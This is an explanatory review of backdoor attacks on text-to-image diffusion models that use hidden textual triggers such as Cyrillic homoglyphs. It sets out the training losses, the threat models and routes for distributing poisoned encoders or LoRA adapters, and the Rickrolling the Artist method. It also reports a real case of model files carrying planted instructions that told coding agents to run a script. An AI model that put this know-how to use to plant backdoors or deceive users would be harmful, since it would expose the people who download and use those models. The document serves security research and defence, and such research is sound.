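# Backdoor attacks on text-to-image diffusion models through hidden textual triggers

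## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and what a backdoor changes

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a model. A feature of the prompt, called the trigger, activates the backdoor, and the model then generates a picture showing what the attacker chose beforehand, called the target. The trigger can be a character, a word, a sentence structure or a meaning. On a clean prompt, one without the trigger, the model appears to work as it did before.

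The idea of a backdoor comes from image classifiers, where a small colour pattern in a photograph could make the model output a label chosen by the attacker. Most of the experiments on text-to-image models use Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, alter and upload again.

### From words to a picture

Software first splits a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), Stable Diffusion puts the text into lower case, splits it by a method that keeps common character sequences whole, and pads the result with filler tokens to a fixed length. Software distinguishes characters by code number, not by shape, so "a phôto of a dog", an example from *BlackMirror* (2026), yields different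 tokens, though a person skimming it may see no difference.

The text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding, with one list of numbers for each token. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, this encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the underlying architecture with a text encoder trained jointly with the rest of the system. Stable Diffusion instead uses CLIP's pretrained encoder, so the encoder is a separate part that someone can swap out.

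The denoiser, the network that removes the noise, works on a compressed version of the image, which saves a great deal of computation. In training, an image encoder compresses a captioned picture, the training program adds noise to the result, and the denoiser has to predict that noise. Its training minimises the denoising loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

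Here $z$ is the compressed picture, $\epsilon$ is the random noise added to it, and $z_t$ is the noisy result at time step $t$, which sets the amount of noise. The caption's embedding is $c$. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts $\epsilon$. The double bars with the exponent give the squared error between the added and predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures, captions, noises and time steps. The denoiser learns to use the caption because it helps in guessing what lies under the noise.

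Generation runs the other way. The program draws pure noise, and the denoiser predicts the noise in it, given the embedding of "a photo of a dog". The program removes part of that noise and repeats the step, often dozens of times, before an image decoder expands the compressed result into pixels. At each step there are in fact two predictions, one with the embedding and one with an empty prompt, $\emptyset$. Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, give the combination as

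$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\emptyset)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\emptyset)\big)$$

where $s$, the guidance scale, is at least 1. The scale multiplies whatever difference the text makes, and a trigger is part of the text.

The embedding enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c$$

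The term $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's intermediate description of each region of the picture. Three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, convert the picture and the text into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. Multiplying $Q$ by the transpose of $K$ scores how well each region matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each region then receives a blend of the values in those proportions. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image generators, describes the weights as a soft alignment that determines which parts of the text influence which parts of the image. The word "dog" typically gets a large weight in regions where the dog is forming. Researchers plot these weights as one attention map per word, and several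 detectors use these maps.

The keys and values depend only on the prompt and the weights, so they stay the same through all the denoising steps, while the queries change with the picture. A single change to $c$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ therefore influences every step of every later generation.

Newer models keep this outline but have more parts. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder and tripled the size of the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 3, which *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) examines, also has several text encoders, and its denoiser is a transformer instead of the older U-Net. Version 3.5 keeps this design. Much of the evidence on backdoors still comes from versions 1.4 and 1.5, although *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), for example, reports tests on versions 1.5, XL and 3.5.

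### The two conditions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, define a backdoor by two conditions. In slightly simplified notation they are

$$G(x\mid p^{\tau})\approx G(x\mid p_{\text{target}}),\qquad G(x\mid p)\approx G^{*}(x\mid p)$$

$G(x\mid p)$ is the probability that the altered model produces picture $x$ from prompt $p$, and $G^{*}$ is the same for the original model. The prompt $p^{\tau}$ contains the trigger $\tau$. The first condition requires triggered prompts to produce the target, and the second requires clean prompts to produce what the original model would have made. Both conditions apply to the whole range of pictures a prompt can produce, since different starting noise gives a different picture. Both are approximate, so a backdoor can meet them to varying degrees. The second condition compares the altered model only with the original, so a perfect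 backdoor would keep the original's errors on clean prompts, such as dogs drawn with five legs.

The target can be a whole picture or a change to one. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, sorts targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch pasted into the picture, an added object, a replaced object and an added style. In the narrower version that Wang and colleagues study, the trigger works only when the prompt also names a particular source concept, so it might turn dogs into cats but have no effect on a prompt about a bicycle.

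Most attacks turn the two conditions into two losses and minimise their weighted sum. For triggers in the text, the general formula of Lin and colleagues comes down to

$$L=\alpha\sum\lVert \hat M(y_{\text{trigger}},\epsilon)-M(y_{\text{target}},\epsilon)\rVert^2+\gamma\sum\lVert \hat M(y,\epsilon)-M(y,\epsilon)\rVert^2$$

$M$ is the original model, which stays frozen, and $\hat M$ is the copy that the attacker alters. Both receive the same noise $\epsilon$. The first sum, the backdoor loss, trains the copy to respond to a triggered prompt as the original responds to the target prompt. If the target is one fixed image, that image replaces the original's response. The second sum, the utility loss, keeps the copy's responses to clean prompts $y$ close to the original's. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. Some attacks compare embeddings, others compare noise predictions, and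 others compare the keys and values in cross-attention.

The frozen original model supplies the correct outputs for the second loss, so the attacker does not need to collect examples of good behaviour. When Zhai and colleagues compared their two-loss training with plain poisoning of the training data, the two-loss models always made better pictures from clean prompts, and they also reproduced the target more exactly.

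### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial prompt is text crafted to make an unaltered model produce an output it should not. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) distinguishes adversarial attacks, which change the input while the model is in use, from backdoor attacks, which interfere with its training. Some later attacks edit the finished weights directly, and these also count as backdoor attacks. Someone with a trustworthy copy of the original model can check which kind of attack is at work by running the suspicious prompt through both the copy and the suspect model. An adversarial prompt will usually produce a bad output in the original as well.

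Struppek and colleagues started from an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character can bias the images produced by a model nobody has tampered with. An odd image after a Cyrillic letter therefore does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

Data poisoning, or planting altered examples in training data, is one way to create a backdoor, but it can also do damage without a trigger. Struppek and colleagues mention a classifier that always labels one breed of dog as a cat. Wang and colleagues discuss attacks that use contradictory pairs of text and image to deliberately ruin the quality of an image generator's output. This sort of poisoning spoils a concept for everyone who asks for it, so ordinary users will notice. With a backdoor, the word "dog" still works normally in any prompt that lacks the trigger.

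### Where it can sit

A backdoor can sit in the text encoder, in the denoiser or in an add-on file. A backdoor in the encoder changes only the embedding $c$. The denoiser works normally and draws a cat because $c$ represents a cat. Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of attack cannot produce a target that the denoiser is unable to draw. Zhai and colleagues raise this limit as an objection, arguing that attacks on the encoder have little power to tamper with the image. Their own method changes the denoiser, $\epsilon_\theta$, and can make it paste a particular patch of pixels into a corner. Other attacks on the denoiser change only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$.

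The usual add-on file is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that users load with a large model to add a new style or subject. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite VillanDiffusion as an attack that puts its triggers in the adapter. The large model can then be clean, so inspecting its weights would reveal no backdoor.

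### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts whose pictures show the target. It is easy to count for a classifier, because the output either matches the attacker's label or doesn't. A picture has no label, so a person or a program has to judge whether it shows a cat, for example. Struppek and colleagues thought the result too qualitative for a simple success rate and used similarity measures instead. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each type of backdoor.

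Lin and colleagues evaluated the same attacks with a standard image classifier (ViT) and with GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI that answered yes-or-no questions about each picture. They also used GPT-4o to check how much of the rest of the prompt the picture still showed. The table gives their results for three attacks, each meant to turn a dog into a cat.

| Attack | Success, judged by ViT | Success, judged by GPT-4o | Rest of the prompt preserved |
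|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| BadT2I (Zhai and colleagues) | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% |

EvilEdit fails most of the time according to the ViT classifier but succeeds most of the time according to the other judge. The ViT figures are probably too low, because on clean prompts the same classifier recognised the requested object in only 49 to 54% of these models' pictures. Zhai and colleagues measured 65.8% for BadT2I on the same replacement, using their own classifier and a slightly older Stable Diffusion. The last column also matters because an attack that discards the whole prompt can score almost perfectly on success, but a user who asked for a dog on a beach and got a cat has more reason to be suspicious if the beach is missing too.

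CLIP similarity gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no decision. A clean copy of CLIP converts the picture and a text into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so a higher value means a closer match. Researchers compare triggered pictures with the target text to measure success, and clean pictures with their own prompts to measure damage. However, papers use the name "benign" CLIP score for different measurements. Lin and colleagues compute it on pictures from clean prompts, so a high value is good for the attacker. Zhai and colleagues compare *triggered* pictures with the clean text, so a low value means the attack succeeded.

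The false trigger rate measures how precise a trigger is. It is the share of prompts containing only part of the trigger that still activate the backdoor. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use it for triggers defined by meaning. When they trained without a penalty for partial matches, the rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 77.8%. A moderate penalty reduced it to 3.0%. The attack success rate was 100% in both cases, so it would not have shown the difference.

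For the quality of clean pictures the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

An image-recognition network converts thousands of real and generated pictures into lists of numbers. The average list is $\mu_r$ for the real pictures and $\mu_g$ for the generated ones. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the numbers vary together, and $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means that the generated pictures, as a group, are more like the real ones.

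FID is a weak test of the second condition because it compares groups of images and doesn't measure whether a given prompt still produces the same picture. LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, is a better test. Researchers give the original and altered models the same clean prompt and the same noise, then compare the two images. When Chen and colleagues tested their own attack, its FID was 23.8, slightly better than the untouched model's 24.5. But its LPIPS was 0.33, compared with 0.18 for Rickrolling the Artist, so it had changed individual pictures more than that attack did.

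FID values also aren't comparable across papers. Zhang and colleagues report an FID of 72.1 for Rickrolling the Artist, against 19.1 for the clean model, which would be severe damage. Chen and colleagues report 24.8 against 24.5 for the same attack, which is almost no damage.

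## Who could plant a trigger, and who would set it off

In the experiments behind these scores, the researchers plant the backdoor, run the model and type the trigger themselves. In a real attack, different people might do each of these. A threat model states the assumptions about what the attacker controls, how a victim comes to run the altered model, and who puts the trigger into a prompt. These assumptions differ considerably across papers on image generators, and a trigger that is useful under one set can be useless under another.

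### What the attacker controls

Most of the attacks start from released weights. Struppek and colleagues assume an attacker who has a clean copy of the text encoder and a small collection of prompts, which anyone could gather from public websites. This attacker has no access to the encoder's original training data and doesn't know what software the victim will use the encoder in. Applications usually use the encoder unchanged, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive further training. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) describes a similar attacker, who alters the encoder and releases it on a third-party platform. In *BadBlocks* (2025), the attacker puts the backdoor into the diffusion model, then uploads the model to a public site such as Hugging Face or GitHub and presents it as harmless.

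Zhai and colleagues assume the attacker controls the training. In one scenario, the victim trains a model on an untrustworthy cloud platform or hires an outside organisation to do it, and that organisation plants the backdoor. In the other, the attacker releases a backdoored model as clean, and the victim fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on the victim's own pictures. This fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor. In both scenarios, the attacker doesn't know what prompts the victim will use.

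An attacker can also put the backdoor in an add-on file instead of the large model. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one such attack, called PoisonLoRA. The attacker needs only consumer hardware to make the file, a LoRA adapter that is often between 2 and 200 megabytes. However, the attacker can't know which version of the large model a user will load the adapter with, how strongly the user will apply it, or which other adapters the user will add, so the backdoor has to work in all these combinations.

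The weakest attacker controls only some image-caption pairs in a public dataset. Somebody else runs the training, so this attacker can't add the utility loss that protects clean prompts or be sure that the trainer will use the altered pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that an attacker can manipulate a massive public dataset. Their objection is strong for a base model trained on billions of pairs, but weaker for a model fine-tuned on a small dataset, where a few dozen altered pairs could be a large share of the total.

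Their own comparison is inconclusive. They applied five poisoning methods to training sets of 50 samples, with a fifth of the samples poisoned, and no method produced the target in more than 7.4% of the images. But they were training adapters, and they acknowledge that most existing attacks were designed for full fine-tuning on large datasets.

### How the altered model reaches a victim

Few people can afford to train an image generator from scratch, so most users depend on weights someone else trained. In *TWIST*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about text encoders, which many users download from Hugging Face or from Civitai, a site for sharing image models and adapters. Chen, Li and colleagues cite a case study reporting that users trained 868,069 adapters a month on Civitai. The most popular adapters have hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads.

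Users typically choose an adapter by its preview pictures, title and ratings, and they have no practical way to inspect the weights. *BadBlocks* similarly observes that people check whether a whole model can do the job they want. A model with a good backdoor passes this check because it works normally when the trigger is absent.

The victim may not choose the model. Struppek and colleagues note that many people set up a model using online tutorials and ready-made code. If the code names the wrong repository, everyone who copies it gets the wrong weights. An attacker could publish such code on GitHub, or register a web address nearly identical to the real one. PoisonGPT is a precedent for the look-alike model. Its makers altered a language model to give false information and uploaded it to a public hub. This was a demonstration, although AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the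 Linux Kernel* counts it as having happened in the wild.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested part of the route for adapters by uploading poisoned ones to Civitai and LibLib, a similar Chinese site. All of them passed the sites' checks and then worked in the sites' own online generators, so a victim wouldn't have to download anything. The checks the researchers describe cover preview pictures and copies of existing files, and neither site inspected the weights for hidden behaviour. The researchers kept the uploads private and deleted them afterwards, and they don't claim that the files would have survived later rescans or user complaints. They reported the problem to both sites, which acknowledged it but gave no detailed plans for fixing it.

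Their evidence that people would download a poisoned adapter is weaker. The proposed lure is a free look-alike of a popular adapter, often one that normally costs money. In a pilot, "benign-looking variants" of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. The poisoned uploads were private, so the pilot can show only that users readily download copies by strangers, not that a backdoor would spread.

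If a backdoored adapter did get into circulation, its users might unknowingly spread the backdoor. People often merge several adapters into a new one and upload the result under their own names, and the merged file can still contain the backdoor.

### Who types the trigger

An attacker who intends to type the trigger wants one that nobody else will type by accident. Chen, Li and colleagues use a made-up password. Their adapter produces pictures in its advertised style unless the prompt contains the password, which makes the pictures sexual or bloody. They suggest that the attacker could sell the password to customers. Zhai and colleagues have the same use in mind when they describe a backdoor that evades a pornography filter. The prompt looks harmless, so a filter that checks only the words lets it through.

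This plan makes sense only on a filtered service that somebody else runs, because attackers could use an unfiltered model on their own computers. A service could also check the finished picture, which the trigger doesn't disguise. Chen, Li and colleagues didn't try these targets on Civitai or LibLib, because the sites' rules forbid such pictures. They tested only advertising and phishing there, so their success doesn't show that a secret trigger would get forbidden pictures past the filters.

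An attacker who wants to surprise a user has to get the trigger into that user's prompt unnoticed, and a look-alike letter or an invisible character works well for this. Struppek and colleagues propose using a malicious prompt tool to insert the trigger. Prompt tools offer to improve a prompt by replacing words or adding keywords, and a malicious one could also replace a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one. The user could then get a violent or pornographic picture, or one that demeans a particular group of people.

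A user can also activate the backdoor by copying a prompt that contains the trigger. Copying and pasting preserves the character's code number, so the trigger stays intact. A user who retypes the prompt will normally enter the ordinary letter and get an ordinary picture. *Tuning Just Enough* calls this route realistic because people frequently copy prompts from untrusted sources. That is plausible, but the paper gives no figures on how often it happens. The attacker also has to get both the altered model and the altered prompt to the same person, because a clean model has no backdoor for the prompt to activate.

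When the trigger is an ordinary word, users supply it themselves. In one of the tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, a prompt that mentioned sportswear produced clothes with a Nike logo. In another, the word "sexy" made a phishing link appear in the picture (the website didn't exist). They also suggest that the attack could be used for propaganda, such as putting a politician's face in heroic scenes, although they didn't test that. Other attacks use two ordinary words that people might well put in the same prompt.

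A common trigger affects more users, so more people may notice the backdoor. The target therefore has to look like something the model might have drawn anyway, such as a logo on a sports shirt rather than a violent scene in response to a harmless prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could dismiss the logo as a random artefact. Their control test supports this, since about 4% of the pictures made with a clean adapter from the same kind of prompt also showed the brand.

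It isn't always clear who would type the triggers that researchers use. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* tested its detector on six triggers from five attacks. Two of them, "beautiful cat" and "cool car", are phrases that anyone might type. The Cyrillic "o" and the zero-width space, which is invisible on screen, would probably arrive in copied text. The sentence "I like this photo." could come from a user or from a prompt tool. The last, "A Object:", is ungrammatical and hardly anyone would type it by chance, so it suits an attacker with direct access to the prompt. A high success rate for such a trigger means that the model responds to it, but doesn't measure how often a victim would see the result.

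Zhai and colleagues mention that a model's owner could also plant a trigger, using the backdoor as a watermark. The owner types the secret trigger into a suspect model, and if the expected picture appears, the model is probably a copy. Here too, the trigger should be one that nobody else will type.

### Open weights, closed services and the models tested

With open weights, an attacker can alter one copy of the model and use a clean copy as a reference during training. A closed service keeps its weights on the company's computers and customers only send prompts, so an outsider can't substitute an altered copy. The remaining routes are a dishonest employee or training contractor, poisoned training data, or an outside component, such as a text encoder, that the company builds into its product. Published experiments have mostly used open models, so they provide little direct evidence of how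 well these routes would work.

Closed weights reduce the number of possible attackers, but they also prevent customers from comparing the model with a trusted original or running a detector that needs access to the model's internal calculations. On sites that generate pictures with adapters uploaded by users, the person typing the prompt can't examine the weights either, even though a stranger may have supplied some of them.

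Even among open models, coverage is uneven. The table shows where some of the main tests took place.

| Model | What researchers tested |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | Most of the published attacks and defences |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Detection, in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Encoder attacks with four types of target, in *Tuning Just Enough* |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Detection of one attack, Rickrolling the Artist, in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* |
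| PixArt-α | Detection, in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* |
| FLUX | An attack on one text encoder that turns a dog into a cat, in *TWIST* |

The adapter tests by Chen, Li and colleagues also cover eight popular community models, such as DreamShaper, but these are variants of Stable Diffusion rather than new designs.

Results from older versions of Stable Diffusion may not carry over to newer ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a single text encoder, so whoever alters it controls all the information the denoiser receives about the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 combines the output of three text encoders, and a user might load one poisoned encoder alongside two clean ones. *Tuning Just Enough* found that the smallest set of encoders an attacker has to alter depends on the target. An attacker who can get only one encoder onto the victim's computer therefore has fewer options than with version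 1.5.

But people still build on the older versions. Chen, Li and colleagues counted 261 new adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on LibLib in one month in the summer of 2025, almost three years after the model's release.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a real attacker distributing a text-to-image model with a hidden trigger. The known examples come from researchers.

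The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that there have been none. If sharing sites don't inspect weights for hidden behaviour, they are unlikely to find it. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, adds that successful sabotage in general may never become public, because victims are reluctant to admit it and attackers have no reason to advertise it. But there would also be no reports if nobody had tried, so the lack of reports isn't evidence of hidden attacks either.

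There is better evidence that attackers use model-sharing sites. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads between them. Two had a Windows program for remotely controlling the victim's computer attached to the end of the model file. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the instructions were to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

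That is a textual trigger that innocent users will type all the time. But it was in the chat template, a small script that prepares each prompt for the model, rather than in the weights. The case therefore shows that attackers can deliver rigged model files to users through a major site, but not that any of them have trained a backdoor into a model.

Five repositories in 3.3 million is about one in 650,000, which suggests that the kinds of tampering the scan could recognise are rare. The scan could miss a backdoor in the weights, which involves no extra program or suspicious script. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that all five repositories were disabled by November 29, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another distribution service, where it had 173 downloads. Disabling the repositories also did not remove the copies people had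 already downloaded.

Two other reports are closer to the tools people use for image generation. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes a Hugging Face repository labelled as LoRA weights. Loading its files ran hidden code that searched the computer for sensitive information and contacted outside servers. The site had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still open it. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in diffusers, a software library for running diffusion models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

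These cases make the delivery routes more believable, but they also raise doubt about why an attacker would choose a backdoor. An attacker who can persuade people to load a model file may be able to steal their passwords, which is worth more to most criminals than changing a picture. A backdoor makes more sense for someone, such as an advertiser or a propagandist, who wants to influence the pictures themselves and stay unnoticed for a long time. For that purpose, an adapter triggered by an ordinary word is probably the most realistic of the published designs, since the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's prompts. Rare-character triggers are easier to study, but the attacker must also find a way to get those characters into the prompt.

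## A look-alike letter in the text encoder: Rickrolling the Artist

The best-known rare-character trigger is the Cyrillic "o" used in *Rickrolling the Artist*, the first backdoor attack on an image generator's text encoder. Struppek and colleagues released the paper in November 2022, a few months after Stable Diffusion became public, and presented it at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023. *BadBlocks* describes it as the first work to use special characters in the prompt as triggers.

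The title refers to an internet prank in which people are unexpectedly shown a Rick Astley music video. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a boat on a lake, but one "o" in the prompt is Cyrillic, so the model draws Rick Astley instead.

### Letters that look the same

Homoglyphs are characters that look identical or nearly identical but have different code numbers. In Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, the Latin "o" is U+006F, the Cyrillic "o" is U+043E, and the Greek omicron, which looks the same, is U+03BF. Fraudsters have long used such letters to register web addresses that seem to belong to well-known companies.

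Converting the prompt to lower case doesn't remove the difference, because the Cyrillic "o" is already lower case. With that letter in it, "boat" no longer matches the vocabulary's entry for "boat", so the tokenizer splits the word into several smaller tokens.

*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) shows how foreign letters bias an unaltered model. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was given the prompt "A photo of an actress" with one "o" replaced by a look-alike from the Korean, Arabic or Oriya script, it generated women with the features, clothes and jewellery stereotypically associated with that script. A Greek "A" at the start of "A city in bright sunshine" produced cities with traditional Greek architecture.

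The researchers traced this to the text encoder. CLIP groups characters from the same script together. When the researchers added the difference between a Latin and a Korean character to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt, this also made the pictures look Korean. A version of CLIP trained on a hundred languages showed no significant such bias. The standard encoder is probably biased because its training data contained few foreign letters, mostly in captions about the places where people use them.

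The backdoor replaces this accidental response with one the attacker chooses. A Cyrillic letter makes a good trigger because English prompts almost never contain one. A user writing in Russian, however, might activate the backdoor constantly. The experiments used English captions and didn't test this.

### How the encoder learns the trigger

Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of CLIP's text encoder. They freeze one, the teacher, and train the backdoor into the other, the student, which later replaces the original encoder in the image generator.

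Suppose the target is "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". The teacher turns this text into an embedding. The student receives an unrelated caption, such as "A boat on a lake", with the trigger in it. The training program compares the two embeddings and adjusts the student's weights to bring its embedding closer to the teacher's. It repeats this with many captions, so the student learns to respond to the trigger whatever the rest of the sentence describes. The backdoor loss measures how far the student still is from the target:

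$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(y_t),\,\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

$E$ is the teacher and $\tilde E$ is the student. $X$ is a batch of captions, $v$ is one of them, and $v\oplus t$ is the same caption with the trigger $t$ inserted. The target text is $y_t$. The function $d$ measures the distance between two embeddings, for which the researchers use the negative cosine similarity:

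$$d(A,B)=-\frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

Its lowest possible value is −1, when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

The utility loss gives teacher and student the same clean captions $w$, from a separate batch $X'$, and penalises any difference:

$$L_{\text{utility}}=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'} d\big(E(w),\,\tilde E(w)\big)$$

The training minimises the weighted sum

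$$L=L_{\text{utility}}+\beta\,L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of the backdoor relative to normal behaviour.

The whole procedure uses only text. The attacker needs no pictures and never runs the denoiser, which makes the attack cheap.

### A whole picture or a single attribute

The researchers train two versions of the backdoor. In a target prompt attack, a fixed text replaces the user's whole prompt. The training program changes every Latin "o" in the caption to a Cyrillic one, and the teacher always receives the same target text. The 35 short targets include "A large knife", "A soldier fighting in war" and "A pizza topped with corn".

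A target attribute attack is meant to change one aspect of the picture and keep the rest. The program changes one letter in the student's caption. In the teacher's caption, it replaces the whole word containing that letter with the attribute, such as "black and white photo". The student therefore learns to encode the altered word as the attribute. Other attributes include "wearing a hat", "smoking a cigarette" and the styles of several painters.

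With this design, the word containing the trigger loses its own meaning. When the researchers demonstrated added styles, they put the trigger in an extra keyword to keep the main description intact. Lin and colleagues later tested the attribute attack with a black-and-white target. It succeeded in 96.3% of cases, but the pictures preserved only 65.9% of the other content in the prompt, compared with 90.7% for the equivalent style attack from BadT2I. Lin and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because Rickrolling's trigger alters words in the prompt.

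Besides foreign letters, Struppek and colleagues used emoji as triggers, and they trained an encoder to link the word "male" to additional attributes. In another test, politicians' names produced pictures of other politicians and celebrities.

### What the tests found

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The training captions came from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and the test captions came from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Training one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single data-centre graphics processor. Lin and colleagues needed 287 seconds for the whole-prompt version on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with almost four hours for BadT2I's object replacement.

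Struppek and colleagues used zero-shot ImageNet classification to test whether the altered encoder still handled ordinary words correctly. In this test, CLIP's unmodified image encoder converts a photograph into an embedding, the text encoder does the same for each category name, and the name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's is the answer. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP was not trained specifically for these categories. The researchers also trained encoders with only one of the two losses. The table gives averages for a single whole-prompt backdoor.

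| Measure | Original encoder | Utility loss only | Both losses | Backdoor loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of triggered prompts to the target text | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of clean prompts to the original embeddings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 69.82% | 69.11% | 69.24% | 2.21% |
| FID | 17.05 | 17.68 | 17.54 | 155.49 |

With both losses, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. It fell slightly more when the training included no backdoor, so the drop seems to come from retraining the encoder rather than from the backdoor. Without the utility loss (last column), the encoder learns the target almost perfectly but can no longer interpret ordinary text. Results stayed similar when $\beta$, which sets the balance between the losses, varied by a factor of 20. Changing the source of the captions, or using a Greek, Korean or Armenian "o"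 instead, also made little difference.

These averages cover many subjects, so they can miss damage to a few. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that an encoder with a black-and-white backdoor also performed poorly on clean requests for black-and-white photos.

Struppek and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between the triggered pictures and the target text. The average was 0.308, so the triggered pictures matched the target about as well as pictures the original model made from the target text itself, which averaged 0.303. When training left out the backdoor loss, the average was only 0.157. The small difference between 0.308 and 0.303 isn't meaningful, because the first figure covers five target texts and the second covers 35. An average can also hide individual failures, but Lin and colleagues later measured success rates of 95 to 97%, which suggests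 that there were few.

Another measure, the z-score, tests whether the trigger makes different prompts look alike to the encoder:

$$z=\frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average similarity between the embeddings of two different prompts, with or without the trigger, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that similarity for clean prompts. The score rose from 0.39 in the original encoder to about 102 in the backdoored one, which shows that prompts about boats, cats and tables received almost the same embedding when they contained the trigger. The formula divides by the variance, so the score isn't a number of standard deviations, despite its name.

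One encoder can hold many backdoors, each with its own trigger. The researchers trained up to 32 at once, using look-alikes of several letters. With more whole-prompt backdoors, the z-score and the similarity to the target texts declined and ImageNet accuracy dropped slightly, but the triggered pictures still reliably showed their targets. Attribute backdoors hardly affected any of the measures, even with 32 of them.

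The researchers also put an encoder with 32 backdoors into CLIP Retrieval, an image search engine, without further changes. They searched for "A boat on a lake, oil painting" 32 times, with a different trigger character each time, and the search engine found pictures close to the corresponding targets. So the backdoors also work in software that uses the encoder but doesn't generate pictures.

### Where the attack falls short

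Struppek and colleagues report that the whole-prompt attack sometimes leaves traces of the original request in the picture, particularly when the trigger is in an additional keyword. In some cases they had to change more than one letter to remove these traces.

CLIP's text encoder probably explains part of this, because each token's part of the embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. A trigger can't alter what the denoiser receives for earlier words, so if "boat" comes before the trigger, the denoiser still gets some information about a boat.

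The attribute attack sometimes fails to change people with a very distinctive appearance, such as the actor Steve Carell, the paper's example. In the homoglyph paper, Struppek and colleagues similarly note that a celebrity's name can suppress the cultural bias from a foreign letter. A famous name seems to determine a face so strongly that a weaker instruction in the same prompt has little effect.

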